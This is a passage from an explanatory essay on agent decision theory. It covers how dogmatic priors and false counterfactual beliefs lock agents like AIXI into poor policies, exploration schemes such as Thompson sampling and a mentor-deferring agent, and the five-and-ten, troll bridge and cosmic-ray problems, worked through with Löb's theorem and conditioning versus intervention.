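The same construction works for any number of agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, one for each agent, there are beliefs that make those policies a subjective equilibrium. In the two-button box, "always left" and "press right only on prime-numbered steps" can each be a subjective equilibrium, given suitable beliefs. We therefore can't judge how good agents' policies are just from knowing that they have reached a subjective equilibrium.

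The proof for embedded agents combines three universes. Suppose the true universe has a weight of 0.9899. A punishing universe, where everything is random until the agent deviates and all rewards are zero afterwards, has a weight of 0.01, and a universe where everything stays random has 0.0001. The agent follows a deterministic policy in the true universe, so deviating has probability zero there, and an agent considering a deviation rules that universe out. The history followed by the deviation has the same probability in both remaining universes, so the ratio of their weights stays at 100 to 1, and the agent is 99% sure that deviating would make all later rewards zero. The proof then shrinks both small weights towards zero, with the random universe's weight shrinking faster. In the limit, the agent's on-path predictions are exactly true, and it is certain that it would get no more reward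 if it deviated.

An embedded agent can therefore be locked into a policy by a hypothesis to which it gives very little weight. AIXI is a dualistic agent, so all its hypotheses predict what would follow any action, and the punishing environment had to outweigh the ordinary ones. An embedded agent's hypotheses also predict its own behaviour, so when it considers a deviation, only the universes in which it deviates count. The punishing universe only has to outweigh the others among these.

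The result also holds for dualistic agents, because a subjective equilibrium also constrains their beliefs only on-path. Meulemans and colleagues use the embedded agent's percept predictions, including the zero rewards after a deviation, as a dualistic agent's model of the environment. The dualistic agent believes that deviating would cause ruin, while the embedded agent may take a deviation as a sign that it lives in a ruined universe. Both assign the same probabilities to percepts, so they rank their policies the same way.

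Ann the shopkeeper knew her own payoffs, so the worst she could fear from a price cut was the worst Bob could do to her. In Meulemans and colleagues' general setting, rewards are part of the percept and agents have to learn about them, so an agent can expect zero reward after a deviation whatever the others do. However, the policies have to be deterministic. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two buttons has both buttons on-path, so its beliefs would have to include the true rates of 0.6 and 0.8, and tossing the coin is not a best response to those rates.

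The proposition shows that suitable beliefs exist for every set of policies, but not that agents would learn them. Leike and Hutter's theorem is stronger in this respect, because it starts from a prior that covers every computable environment and applies from the agent's first step.

### Choosing a better prior

One way to exclude dogmatic priors might be to allow only universal machines that can simulate some standard machine with a short program, and that the standard machine can simulate with a short program in return. Leike and Hutter calculate that, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, their dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to simulate the standard one. The program that simulates the dogmatic machine on the standard one has to include a description of the policy, which is short if the policy is simple. The rule would therefore exclude dogmatic priors for complicated policies but could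 allow one for a simple policy, such as always pressing left. It also doesn't specify which machine should be the standard. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine by looking for a stable distribution over all machines, based on how easily they simulate one another, but no such distribution exists.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adapts the construction to classes of environments that do not contain their own mixture, so it does not depend on special features of AIXI's hypotheses either. Each environment gets a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows the policy, but it punishes any deviation. The prior gives the twin much more weight than the original.

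A reasonable prior can also end exploration, as the gambler's did, even in an agent that explores at first. In an example from *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one action always yields a reward of 0.5. The other either yields 0 forever or switches to 1 at some unknown step and stays there. The agent starts with even odds that the switch never happens, thinks an early switch more likely than a late one, and has a discount factor of 0.9. At the beginning, trying the uncertain action once is worth 0.5875, so the agent explores. But if it tries the action at step 100 and gets 0, the chance that the action will ever yield a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, less than the safe 0.5, so the agent never tries again, even if the switch happens at step 150.

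### Adding exploration

Other replies keep the prior and change how the agent acts. An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis that its experience has not ruled out, however little weight it has. It would therefore deviate from a dogmatic policy if, under any remaining hypothesis, another policy would earn more reward. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves that such agents eventually act optimally, but only for finite and compact classes of environments, which are much more limited than AIXI's.

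Random actions are a simpler way to explore. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) adds them to a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions, and proves that the agent's value comes within a fixed margin of the optimum. The margin depends on the exploration rate, because continuing to act at random lowers the agent's value.

The best-known proposal is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson devised in 1933. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, adapted it to AIXI's setting. The agent repeats three steps:

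1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current posterior weights.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, a period long enough to contain nearly all of the discounted reward.
3. Update the weights and draw again.

With a discount factor of 0.9, an effective horizon that leaves out less than 1% of the discounted reward is 44 steps long.

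Suppose the agent has two hypotheses about the two-button box. Under the true hypothesis, which has a weight of 0.01, the left button pays at a rate of 0.6 and the right at 0.8. Under the punishing hypothesis, which has a weight of 0.99, the left button also pays at 0.6, but a single press of the right button ends all rewards. A Bayesian agent values pressing right at 0.008 and never does it. A Thompson sampler presses left whenever it draws the punishing hypothesis, but about one draw in a hundred selects the true hypothesis, and the sampler then presses right for a whole period. This first happens after about 4,400 steps on average. The first reward from the right button refutes the punishing hypothesis, and the sampler presses right from then on.

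Leike and colleagues prove that for every environment $\mu$ in a countable class to which the prior gives positive weight,

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi_T}\left[V_\mu^*(h_t) - V_\mu^{\pi_T}(h_t)\right] \to 0 \quad\text{as } t \to \infty .$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the Thompson sampler's policy, and $V_\mu^*(h_t)$ is the value of the best policy from the current history on. The expected gap between the value of $\pi_T$ and $V_\mu^*(h_t)$ goes to zero, even with a dogmatic prior. The proof relies on the weight of the true environment never going to zero. The agent therefore keeps drawing the true environment and following its best policy. In the long run, the only environments that keep any weight are ones whose best policies are also nearly optimal in the true environment.

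The guarantee allows infinitely many bad decisions, as long as they become rarer. It also doesn't specify how quickly the agent learns, and the agent can miss out on a lot of reward while learning. In another of their examples, one slot machine pays 0.99 every time, one of 1,000 others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Over 1,000 rounds, a Bayesian agent with a discount factor of 0.9 settles for 0.99 and gives up 10 units of reward, while a Thompson sampler looks for the machine that pays 1 and gives up about 500.

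Thompson sampling does not correct every false counterfactual belief either. The agent only tries policies that are optimal under some hypothesis it still considers plausible. If every such hypothesis predicts less reward from a third button than from either of the other two, the agent may never press it and may stay wrong about its reward. BayesExp, an agent from Tor Lattimore's 2013 thesis, explores more thoroughly. It seeks information for its own sake whenever it expects to learn enough, and it learns to predict the results of policies it does not follow. But Leike and Hutter point out that this exploration requires it to sometimes take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

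Meulemans and colleagues leave adapting Thompson sampling to embedded agents for future research. Exploration is also harder to interpret when others respond to the agent's policy and not only to its actions.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The Thompson sampler did well with the two buttons because the punishing hypothesis was false. Under the agent's prior, that hypothesis was 99 times as likely to be true as false, and if it had been true, the same draw would have ended all rewards. The guarantee would still hold, because it compares the agent with the best policy from the current history, and every policy is optimal once no action can earn a reward.

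No policy can do well in both of these worlds. They are identical until the agent presses right, which is ruinous in one world but necessary for doing well in the other. If mistakes are never permanent, the dilemma disappears. Leike and Hutter mention one such case, in which the agent can always get from any state to any other and its effective horizon grows without limit. There, a Bayesian agent learns to act optimally without any added exploration. Leike and colleagues' proof that a Thompson sampler's average loss per step goes to zero, compared with following the best policy from the start, also relies on the assumption that the agent can recover from mistakes. With a constant discount factor, this assumption is very strong because the agent would have to recover faster and faster.

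*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* shows that an agent must keep trying dangerous things if it is to eventually act optimally in every computable environment. Suppose the agent has tried something dangerous nine times and then stops. There is a computable environment that matches everything it has seen, but in which a tenth attempt would bring maximal rewards forever. The agent has to try again in case it is in that environment, and the same argument applies after the tenth attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37% chance of surviving a hundred attempts and less than a 1% chance of surviving five hundred.

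The resulting theorem says that if the real environment offers no way to get near-maximal rewards forever, an agent with the strongest form of the guarantee will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to bring about its own destruction. Losing that ability would be a severe handicap for an agent in the real world. The paper gives a slightly weaker result for agents whose guarantee covers only their long-run average performance, and concludes that agents using Thompson sampling or BayesExp will also either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy themselves.

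Seen this way, AIXI's reluctance to explore looks reasonable, and the paper says so. One of its authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question and might be missing something enormous.

The paper proposes an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert but must avoid disasters. If the mentor deviates from a dogmatic policy and still collects a reward, Mentee learns that the punishing hypothesis is false without taking the risk itself. But if a better policy requires an action that neither of them ever tries,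 Mentee can go on believing that the action would end badly.

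## The five-dollar bill and the troll bridge: false beliefs that an agent can prove

In the cases so far, the agent lacked evidence. The gambler had never seen the second machine pay, and AIXI had never seen what happens after a deviation. But an agent can also undervalue an alternative when it knows exactly how it and its world work. In the standard example, such an agent has to choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, and it takes the five.

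### The five-and-ten problem

The agent cares only about money, so it should take the ten. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent and its world are both short programs, and each contains the source code of the other:

```
def U():                        # the universe
    if A() == 5:  return 5
    if A() == 10: return 10

def A():                        # the agent
    look for a proof that, for some x and y in {0, 5, 10},
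        (A() == 5 implies U() == x) and (A() == 10 implies U() == y)
    if there is one with x > y: return 5
    if time runs out:           return 10
```

The universe pays the agent the value of whichever bill it takes. The agent looks for a proof about what each choice leads to, rather than running the universe's program. It takes the five only if it can prove that the five pays more. If it searches for long enough, it always finds a proof of this, although one seems impossible, and takes the five.

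The usual way to compare actions is to condition on each of them, but that fails here. The output of a deterministic program is a logical truth, like the result of a long multiplication, and standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1. An ideal Bayesian agent that knows its own code therefore knows its own action. If it is going to take the five, it gives taking the ten a probability of zero. The expected value of taking the ten is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so the agent can't compare the two bills. Real agents can't deduce every logical truth, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that they may still work out their own action before they take it.

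Proofs avoid the division by zero that leaves the ten with no value under conditioning, but in logic the ten has every value at once. The statement "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. For an agent that takes the five, it is therefore true that if it takes the ten, it gets 10, but also that if it takes the ten, it gets nothing, and that if it takes the ten, it gets a million.

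### Löb's theorem

The agent's proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. We can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can express statements about what a program returns or what PA proves. We write $\Box P$ for "PA proves P".

People who trust PA believe that if it proves a statement, the statement is true. One might expect PA to prove this about itself, for each statement P. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that it does so only for statements that it proves anyway. If PA proves "if P is provable, then P", then PA proves P:

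$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P.$$

Let P be "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that PA does not prove 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and the troll bridge depends on it.

Löb's proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself and means "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. PA can check the proof of L, so it proves both L and "L is provable", and from these it proves P. If PA also proves "if P is provable, then P", then P follows. So PA has shown that if L is provable, then P. That is what L means, so PA has proved L. L is therefore provable, and P follows.

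### Proving that ten dollars are worth nothing

Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0". The argument is as follows.

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. The agent finds a proof with $x = 5$ and $y = 0$, given enough time, so it takes the five.
3. The universe pays 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent does not take the ten, so the second half of P starts from something false and is true as well.
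5. So if PA proves P, then P is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 rely only on the code of the two programs, so PA can prove "if P is provable, then P".
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
8. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Every step is valid, and the conclusion, "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 0", is true because the agent doesn't take the ten. PA also proves "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 10", directly from the universe's code. The two statements don't contradict each other, since together they only imply that the agent doesn't take the ten. The mistake is to use the first statement as an estimate of what the ten is worth, because a different program that took the ten in the same position would get 10.

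Demski and Garrabrant call a valuation like this one a "spurious counterfactual." The agent can derive a low value for an action only because that low value keeps it from taking the action. Ann the shopkeeper's fear of a price war also kept her from finding out whether Bob would start one, but it did not make him any more likely to do so. The agent's belief about the ten, read as a logical statement, becomes true because the agent acts on it. More thought does not help, because the agent has already found a correct proof.

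People don't seem to get stuck like this. Someone who knows she will take the ten may still make a strange prediction about taking the five, such as "I'd have to be blind". That prediction is harmless because it concerns the worse option, whereas the formal agent makes its absurd prediction about the better one. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making works here in a way nobody yet understands.

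### Shorter proofs and a little doubt

The code above is slightly rigged, as Demski and Garrabrant admit, because the agent takes the five when it finds a proof and the ten by default. A less biased agent would look for any proof of what taking each bill yields, then take the better one. Its choice would depend on the order of its search. If it started with the shortest proofs, it would quickly find that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 10, and it would take the ten.

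That works only because this universe is so simple. Vladimir Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, considers a universe that runs a long computation before it pays out the 10. The direct proof gets longer because it has to follow the whole computation, while the spurious proof can skip the computation by showing that the agent never reaches it. If the computation is long enough, an agent that starts with the shortest proofs finds the spurious one first. If the long computation ended in a payment of 0, the agent might even make the right choice because of a spurious proof.

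In Slepnev's main example, a separate program supplies an agent with proofs. The agent checks each proof and, if it validly shows that some action is best, takes that action. The program looks for a proof that taking the five pays 5 and doing anything else pays at most 5. If such a proof exists, the agent receives it and takes the five, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists. The agent gets 5 instead of 10, even though the proof it checked is valid. Whoever selects the proofs can therefore influence what an agent does, even if the agent accepts only valid ones.

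Another common suggestion is that a real agent is never certain of anything. It might know its source code but not whether its hardware will run the code correctly. Demski and Garrabrant reply that a little uncertainty often doesn't block the spurious proof. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, and that no bill pays more than 10 in any other situation it considers possible. If it proves that the ten pays nothing in the five-and-ten problem, it expects at most $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$ from the ten and at least $0.95 \times 5 = 4.75$ from the five. So it takes the five, and the spurious proof still works.

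If the agent were uncertain about its own action, it could at least condition on taking the ten-dollar bill. But its prediction might not be sensible. If it could take the ten only through a hardware fault, it would be predicting the effects of the fault.

### Playing chicken with the universe

The best-known repair makes the agent do whatever it proves it will not do. Vladimir Nesov came up with this rule, and Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, published an algorithm that uses it. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, which evaluates an agent's whole policy from the standpoint it had before it observed anything. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop, and therefore whether any given statement has a proof. With its help, the agent does the following:

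1. If there is a proof that it will not take some action, it takes that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action, it finds a payoff that provably follows from the action.
3. It takes the action with the highest payoff.

The first step is the chicken rule. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose PA proved that taking the ten pays 0. PA also proves that taking the ten pays 10, so it would prove that the agent does not take the ten. The agent would then take the ten immediately, and PA would have proved something false. If PA proves only true statements, this can't happen. The agent can therefore prove only the real payoffs, 5 and 10, and it takes the ten.

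The agent's action is still determined by its code. But as long as PA is sound, PA cannot prove in advance that the agent will reject an action, so the agent can reason about every action without reaching a contradiction. Slepnev shows that the same agent also takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, where the universe's program uses the agent's program to determine whether the box contains the million.

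Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, proves that something like this rule is unavoidable for a class of simple agents. For each action, his agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order that it knows, and records the first one it can prove. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. If PA proves that the agent will not take an action, every payoff is provable for that action, so the agent records whichever payoff it checks first. Suppose the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, and the agent breaks ties in favour of the second bill. His theorem then gives these results:

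| Payoff checked first for bill 1 | Payoff checked first for bill 2 | Earnings if the bills pay 5 and 10 | Earnings if the bills pay 10 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The only order that guarantees the best action in every case starts with the highest possible payoff for every action. A spurious valuation can then only make an action look better than it is, which gives the agent no reason to avoid it. Benson-Tilsen shows that this order has the same effect as the chicken rule.

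He still finds the rule unsatisfying. It seems to sabotage the agent's knowledge of itself, and an agent that could rewrite its own code might delete it. The rule also doesn't work as well for agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious version is to take any action with probability zero, but in one framework this may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal, a positive amount smaller than every positive real number.

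The algorithm also needs a halting oracle, which no computer can provide. An earlier version searched only for proofs up to a certain length, but Slepnev notes that the designer can't work out what length to choose from the decision problem. His algorithm also gives no answer when some action has no provable payoff, which he says happens often in games between players in different positions.

### Putting another program in the agent's place

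A later forum proposal changes what the agent tries to prove. To evaluate taking the ten, the agent asks what the universe would pay if a program that always takes the ten replaced it. The answer is easy to prove because the substitute has only one line of code. The statement being proved no longer mentions the agent's own search, so it cannot become true just because the agent finds a proof of it, and the Löbian argument does not apply.

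This is the designer's method of rerunning the problem with a different program in the gap. Benson-Tilsen had already noted that the method gives correct valuations when the payoff depends only on which action the agent takes. He did not use it, because he wanted to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by logical deduction.

Newcomb's problem shows why that matters. The universe's program calls the agent's program twice, once to fill the boxes and once to determine which boxes the agent takes. Substituting a new program in both calls shows that taking only the closed box pays a million. But the predictor might use a differently written program that always gives the same answer as the agent's. Replacing only exact copies of the agent's program would then leave the prediction unchanged, and taking both boxes would look better. An agent that reasons about its own output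 can prove that the two programs agree, so it takes the prediction into account. In the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, one commenter objects that an agent able to find every place where it appears in the world would already have solved the problem.

### The troll bridge

*Troll Bridge* (Abram Demski, 2019) explains a more basic weakness of the chicken rule with a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10, and wading through the stream is worth 0. A troll under the bridge blows it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", and being on the bridge when it explodes is worth −10.

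In the basic version, a dumb reason means faulty logic. The troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Mathematicians are about as sure that PA is consistent as they are of anything, so the bridge is safe.

Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, whose *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* uses a very simple agent. In terms of the bridge, it crosses if it can prove that crossing is worth 10, and otherwise wades. This agent has the chicken rule built in. Anything follows from a false assumption, so if PA proved that the agent would not cross, it would also prove that crossing is worth 10, and the agent would cross.

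The agent can nevertheless prove that crossing would be a disaster:

1. Suppose PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. According to its code, it must have found a proof that crossing is worth 10.
4. PA therefore proves two different payoffs for crossing, which means it proves that the agent does not cross.
5. PA can also check the proof that the agent found in step 3, and from the agent's code it proves that the agent does cross.
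6. PA is therefore inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
7. So if "crossing gives −10" is provable, then crossing does give −10. PA can carry out this whole argument, and by Löb's theorem it proves that crossing gives −10.

Since PA is consistent, the agent finds no proof that crossing is worth 10, so it wades through the stream. *Troll Bridge* makes the two assumptions in the opposite order and applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. A commenter pointed out that this step is not valid in general. Making the assumptions in the order above fixes the proof.

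The chicken rule does not help, because it guarantees only that PA can't rule out crossing. In every scenario PA leaves open where the agent crosses, PA is inconsistent, so the agent's reasoning about crossing is about what happens when its own logic is inconsistent. This does no harm in the five-and-ten problem, where a bill is worth the same whatever the agent's reason for taking it, but the troll's response depends on why the agent crosses.

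Demski also considers an agent that weighs risks, in case the first agent is just too demanding in refusing to cross without a proof. The new agent assigns probability zero to everything that PA refutes. Its chicken rule is to take any action that has probability zero. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected utility. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

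Suppose it is provable that crossing gives −10, and suppose the agent crosses. Crossing cannot have had the higher expected utility, so the agent must have crossed because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. Löb's theorem again turns this argument into a proof that crossing gives −10. The agent is then certain that crossing gives −10, so it does not cross.

An agent that gave its logic a 1% chance of being inconsistent, and treated crossing as a gamble on that, would expect

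$$0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times (-10) = 9.8$$

from crossing, compared with 0 from wading. The agent in the example does not weigh these chances at all. Demski notes that it would refuse to cross even if an explosion cost it only a millionth of a unit.

Experience may not correct this belief either. He says, without giving the proof, that an agent that learns to assign probabilities to mathematical statements and sometimes explores at random could cross safely many times, then stop once it finds the Löbian argument. A reinforcement learner that does no logical reasoning is not vulnerable to this argument, and if it starts out optimistic about the bridge, it keeps crossing.

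### Is it a mistake not to cross?

Demski accepts that an agent acting only on proofs has to stay off the bridge, because it can't prove that its own logic is consistent. But he objects to its certainty that the bridge would explode if it crossed. The agent ought to be unsure what would happen, but it reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

Not everyone agrees that this reasoning is faulty. One commenter rephrased it in a way that sounds sensible. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is safe, and therefore that its own proof system is consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will explode. Another commenter pointed out that the agent is right about what kind of program it is, because an observer who knew its code and saw it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion. A third agreed about the observer but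 said that the agent, when deciding, should consider only what its action causes.

This resembles the dispute about the parasite and the kitten, in which an evidential agent leaves the kitten alone because petting it is a symptom of infection. The agent at the bridge likewise treats crossing as a symptom of inconsistency. Demski makes the same comparison with a standard problem in which a hidden lesion causes both smoking and cancer. But people who pet kittens are infected more often, and a survey could confirm it. At the bridge, the link between crossing and disaster exists only because the agent would otherwise refuse to cross.

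Demski illustrates the circularity with chess. A player sees that she can win in four moves if she puts her queen in danger. She thinks only weak players do that, and that a weak player would bungle the moves that follow, so she decides against it. In the discussion, he concedes that it can be sensible to expect more mistakes after a move that looks foolish. If a player has an independent reason to think she makes such moves on her bad days, she should take it into account. The reasoning is circular when the expected mistakes are her only reason for thinking the move foolish.

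By that standard, the case against the agent is strongest in the version with probabilities. That agent could cross as a calculated risk, and it has no independent reason to think crossing is foolish. A program that simply crossed would earn 10 under the troll's rule in either version. But some defenders of proof-based agents consider the problem unfair, because they think the agent may reasonably treat crossing as settling whether PA is consistent. Demski agrees that his example's force depends almost entirely on whether that is reasonable.

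Andrew Jacob Sauer objected in August 2019 that an agent that was confident but not certain of its own consistency would cross, because the expected utility is positive. Demski replied that even an uncertain agent becomes fully convinced that crossing gives −10 once it finds the proof. Sauer answered that an agent with limited time might act before it found the proof. Demski thinks a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches can cover this case, but only with further assumptions, because a limited search might not find the right proof.

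The argument also depends on details of the agent's code. A commenter noticed that it fails if the agent crosses by default whenever it finds no useful proof. Demski responds by changing the troll so that it also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. Even without that change, he would worry if an agent's good sense depended on something as arbitrary as its default action.

### The logical "if" and the counterfactual "if"

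Both problems come from using a logical "if" where a decision needs a counterfactual one. To choose well, the agent needs to know what it would get if it took the ten. Benson-Tilsen calls the truth of a statement like "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 0" an accident, because it does not result from any relationship between the universe and agents that take the ten.

In the bridge problem, Eisenstat says the error is the step from "the agent crosses" to "the agent must have found a proof". The search for a proof causes the action, so this step reasons from an effect to its cause. That is valid in logic, but it is not how we work out what would happen if the agent crossed. The intervention reading of counterfactuals avoids such steps by cutting the links between an action and its causes. Eisenstat notes that nobody has a good equivalent for logic, where a proof contains no causal links to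 cut.

Ordinary theories of counterfactuals don't supply one either. In these theories, a counterfactual is typically about what would be true in a possible situation where the agent acted differently, but a deterministic program with the same code and input returns the same output in every possible situation. If that output isn't 10, "this program returns 10" is as impossible as "7 is an even number". Demski and Garrabrant therefore say that such agents need "counterlogicals", a way to reason about what would follow from something logically impossible.

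Spurious proofs often work by first showing that the agent will not take the action, so one idea was that the genuine consequences of an action might be the ones with shorter proofs. Scott Garrabrant made an informal conjecture along these lines, and Eisenstat devised his example to refute it. In that example, one action pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, while the other always pays 5. PA proves that the first action would pay 0 and has no proof that it would pay anything else, so comparing proof lengths favours the wrong answer.

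In the discussion of *Troll Bridge*, a commenter suggested letting the agent stop thinking, or return to its earlier beliefs, when it notices that a line of reasoning is about to harm it. Demski objected that the harmful proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, before its other conclusions had become reliable. An agent that wrongly judged a line of thought to be harmful would also have no way to discover its mistake.

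A satisfactory replacement would have to give a sensible value to an action even when the agent can prove that it will not take that action. The value should depend on what the action leads to, not on guesses about what must have gone wrong for the agent to take it. The replacement would also have to keep some logical connections, because in Newcomb's problem the agent should recognize that a predictor running an equivalent program will reach the same answer. It is difficult to specify which connections to keep.

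Demski suggests that agents should learn counterfactuals from experience instead of deducing them. The agent's expectation about crossing would have to match what happens when it does cross, but not everything the agent can prove about crossing. An agent that had crossed many similar bridges safely could then keep expecting 10. The commenter worried about an agent that keeps an expectation its own proofs contradict. Demski answered that any solution has to depart from logical implication somewhere, and that anyone who refuses to do so has to accept not crossing the bridge. His test can only check expectations about actions the agent sometimes takes, so it can't correct an agent that has never tried to cross a bridge.

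## The cosmic ray: judging an action by the rare accidents that would cause it

An agent at a fork in a corridor knows that it almost always goes left. A cosmic ray, a fast particle from space, could damage its circuits and send it right, but then it would be insane, with many other bad consequences. So when it considers going right, it expects a disaster. Demski and Garrabrant, who credit the example to Rob Bensinger, use it to show that an agent can be uncertain about its own action and still have absurd counterfactual beliefs.

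Suppose the right path is worth 10 to a sound agent and the left path 5. A damaged agent always goes right and gets −100, because of the damage and not because of the path. The agent goes right by choice with a probability of one in a billion, and through damage with a probability of one in a million. Then

$$P(\text{damage} \mid \text{right}) = \frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-6} + 10^{-9}} \approx 0.999,$$

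$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{right}] \approx 0.999 \times (-100) + 0.001 \times 10 \approx -99.9 .$$

Only sound agents go left, so going left is worth 5. An agent that conditions on its action therefore goes left, and gets 5 less each time than it would by taking the right path.

The estimate and how often the agent chooses to go right depend on each other. For the right path to look better than the left, deliberate right turns would have to be more than 21 times as common as accidental ones, or about one in every 48,000 decisions. Below that rate the right path looks worse, so the agent has no reason to choose it more often. A second agent could know the same things about the corridor and cosmic rays and differ only in starting out with a habit of going right. It would find that nearly all its right turns were deliberate, so it would value the right path at about 10 and keep taking it.

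### An accurate prediction

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent either divided zero by zero or relied on a spurious proof. Here every probability is positive, and the beliefs are consistent and may even be well calibrated. Among a trillion such agents, about a million go right because of damage and about a thousand go right by choice. Someone who knows only that one of them turned right should give odds of 1,000 to 1 that it is damaged. Seeing the untried machine's payouts would have changed the gambler's mind, but a longer record of which agents went right and what they got would only confirm this agent's estimate.

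The agent's mistake is to use that estimate to make its decision. It needs to know what it would get if it chose to go right, and the thousand agents that chose to go right got 10 each. Instead, it averages over every agent that went right, and nearly all of them did so by accident. Demski and Garrabrant say the agent has gone wrong if this reasoning is why it always goes left. If the right path were worth only 2, the same belief would do no harm.

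### Cutting the link to the ray

Intervention leaves the probability of damage at one in a million:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{right})] = (1 - 10^{-6}) \times 10 + 10^{-6} \times (-100) \approx 10 .$$

This fits the physics, since turning right does not attract cosmic rays. The result also doesn't depend on how often the agent chooses to go right, so a habit of going left can no longer sustain itself.

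But the agent needs a causal model, and the record of the trillion agents doesn't supply one. It shows that damage and right turns go together, which would also be true if something on the right path damaged the agents that took it. In that case, going left would be correct. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* says conditioning has an advantage because probabilistic independence is clearly defined, while many philosophers find causal influence obscure. Bertrand Russell wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy.

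The model must also specify the agent's decision, which an embedded agent has to find among the events in its own circuits. It could pick the output of its program or the movement of its wheels. Either choice gives the right answer in the corridor, but the choice matters in Newcomb's problem because the predictor may have run the same program.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle

The smoking lesion problem in philosophy has the same structure, with a lesion in place of the cosmic ray. A hidden lesion makes people more likely to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is pleasant and harmless. As with the kitten, an agent that evaluates smoking by conditioning on it would abstain, while an agent that evaluates it as an intervention would smoke.

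Defenders of conditioning reply that the smoker has more evidence than this. Suppose the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, or "tickle", which they can notice before they decide. Among people with the same craving, those who smoke are no more likely to have the lesion than those who abstain. With $T$ for the tickle,

$$P(\text{lesion} \mid \text{smoke}, T) = P(\text{lesion} \mid T).$$

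Once she takes the craving into account, smoking tells her nothing more about the lesion, so conditioning also recommends it, without any causal model.

Eells, in *Rational Decision and Causality*, argues that conditioning gives the same advice as causal decision theory even when a hidden cause produces no craving. He reasons that a rational person acts on her beliefs and desires, so a hidden cause can influence her choice only through them. If she knows what they are, her action gives her no further evidence about the cause. This version of the defence assumed that a common cause makes its effects independent of each other once we know whether it is present. Eells and Sober, in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, later defended conditioning without that assumption.

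In the corridor, the agent would condition on its reasons as well as its action. Suppose the ray acts directly on the wheels and doesn't change the agent's calculation.

| How the agent evaluates going right | Chance of damage | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the action | 0.999 | −99.9 |
| Intervention | 0.000001 | 10 |
| Conditioning on the action and on a calculation that favours right | 0.000001 | 10 |
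| Conditioning on the action and on a calculation that favours left | 1 | −100 |

If the agent supposes that its calculation favours going right, it in effect averages over the thousand agents that chose to go right, and gets the correct value. But its actual calculation favours left, so it could only go right by accident, and knowing its own reasons has made its estimate slightly worse. It could imagine that the calculation had come out the other way, but then it would need some idea of why. If rays can also corrupt the calculation, a calculation that favours going right may result from such damage.

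A self-test would be more like a craving that the agent can notice. Suppose sound agents always pass and one damaged agent in a thousand also passes. Half of the agents that pass and then go right would be damaged, so the agent would value going right at −45. For going right to look better than going left, the test would have to miss fewer than one damaged agent in 21,000. That accuracy may be hard to reach, because a damaged agent would run the test on damaged circuits.

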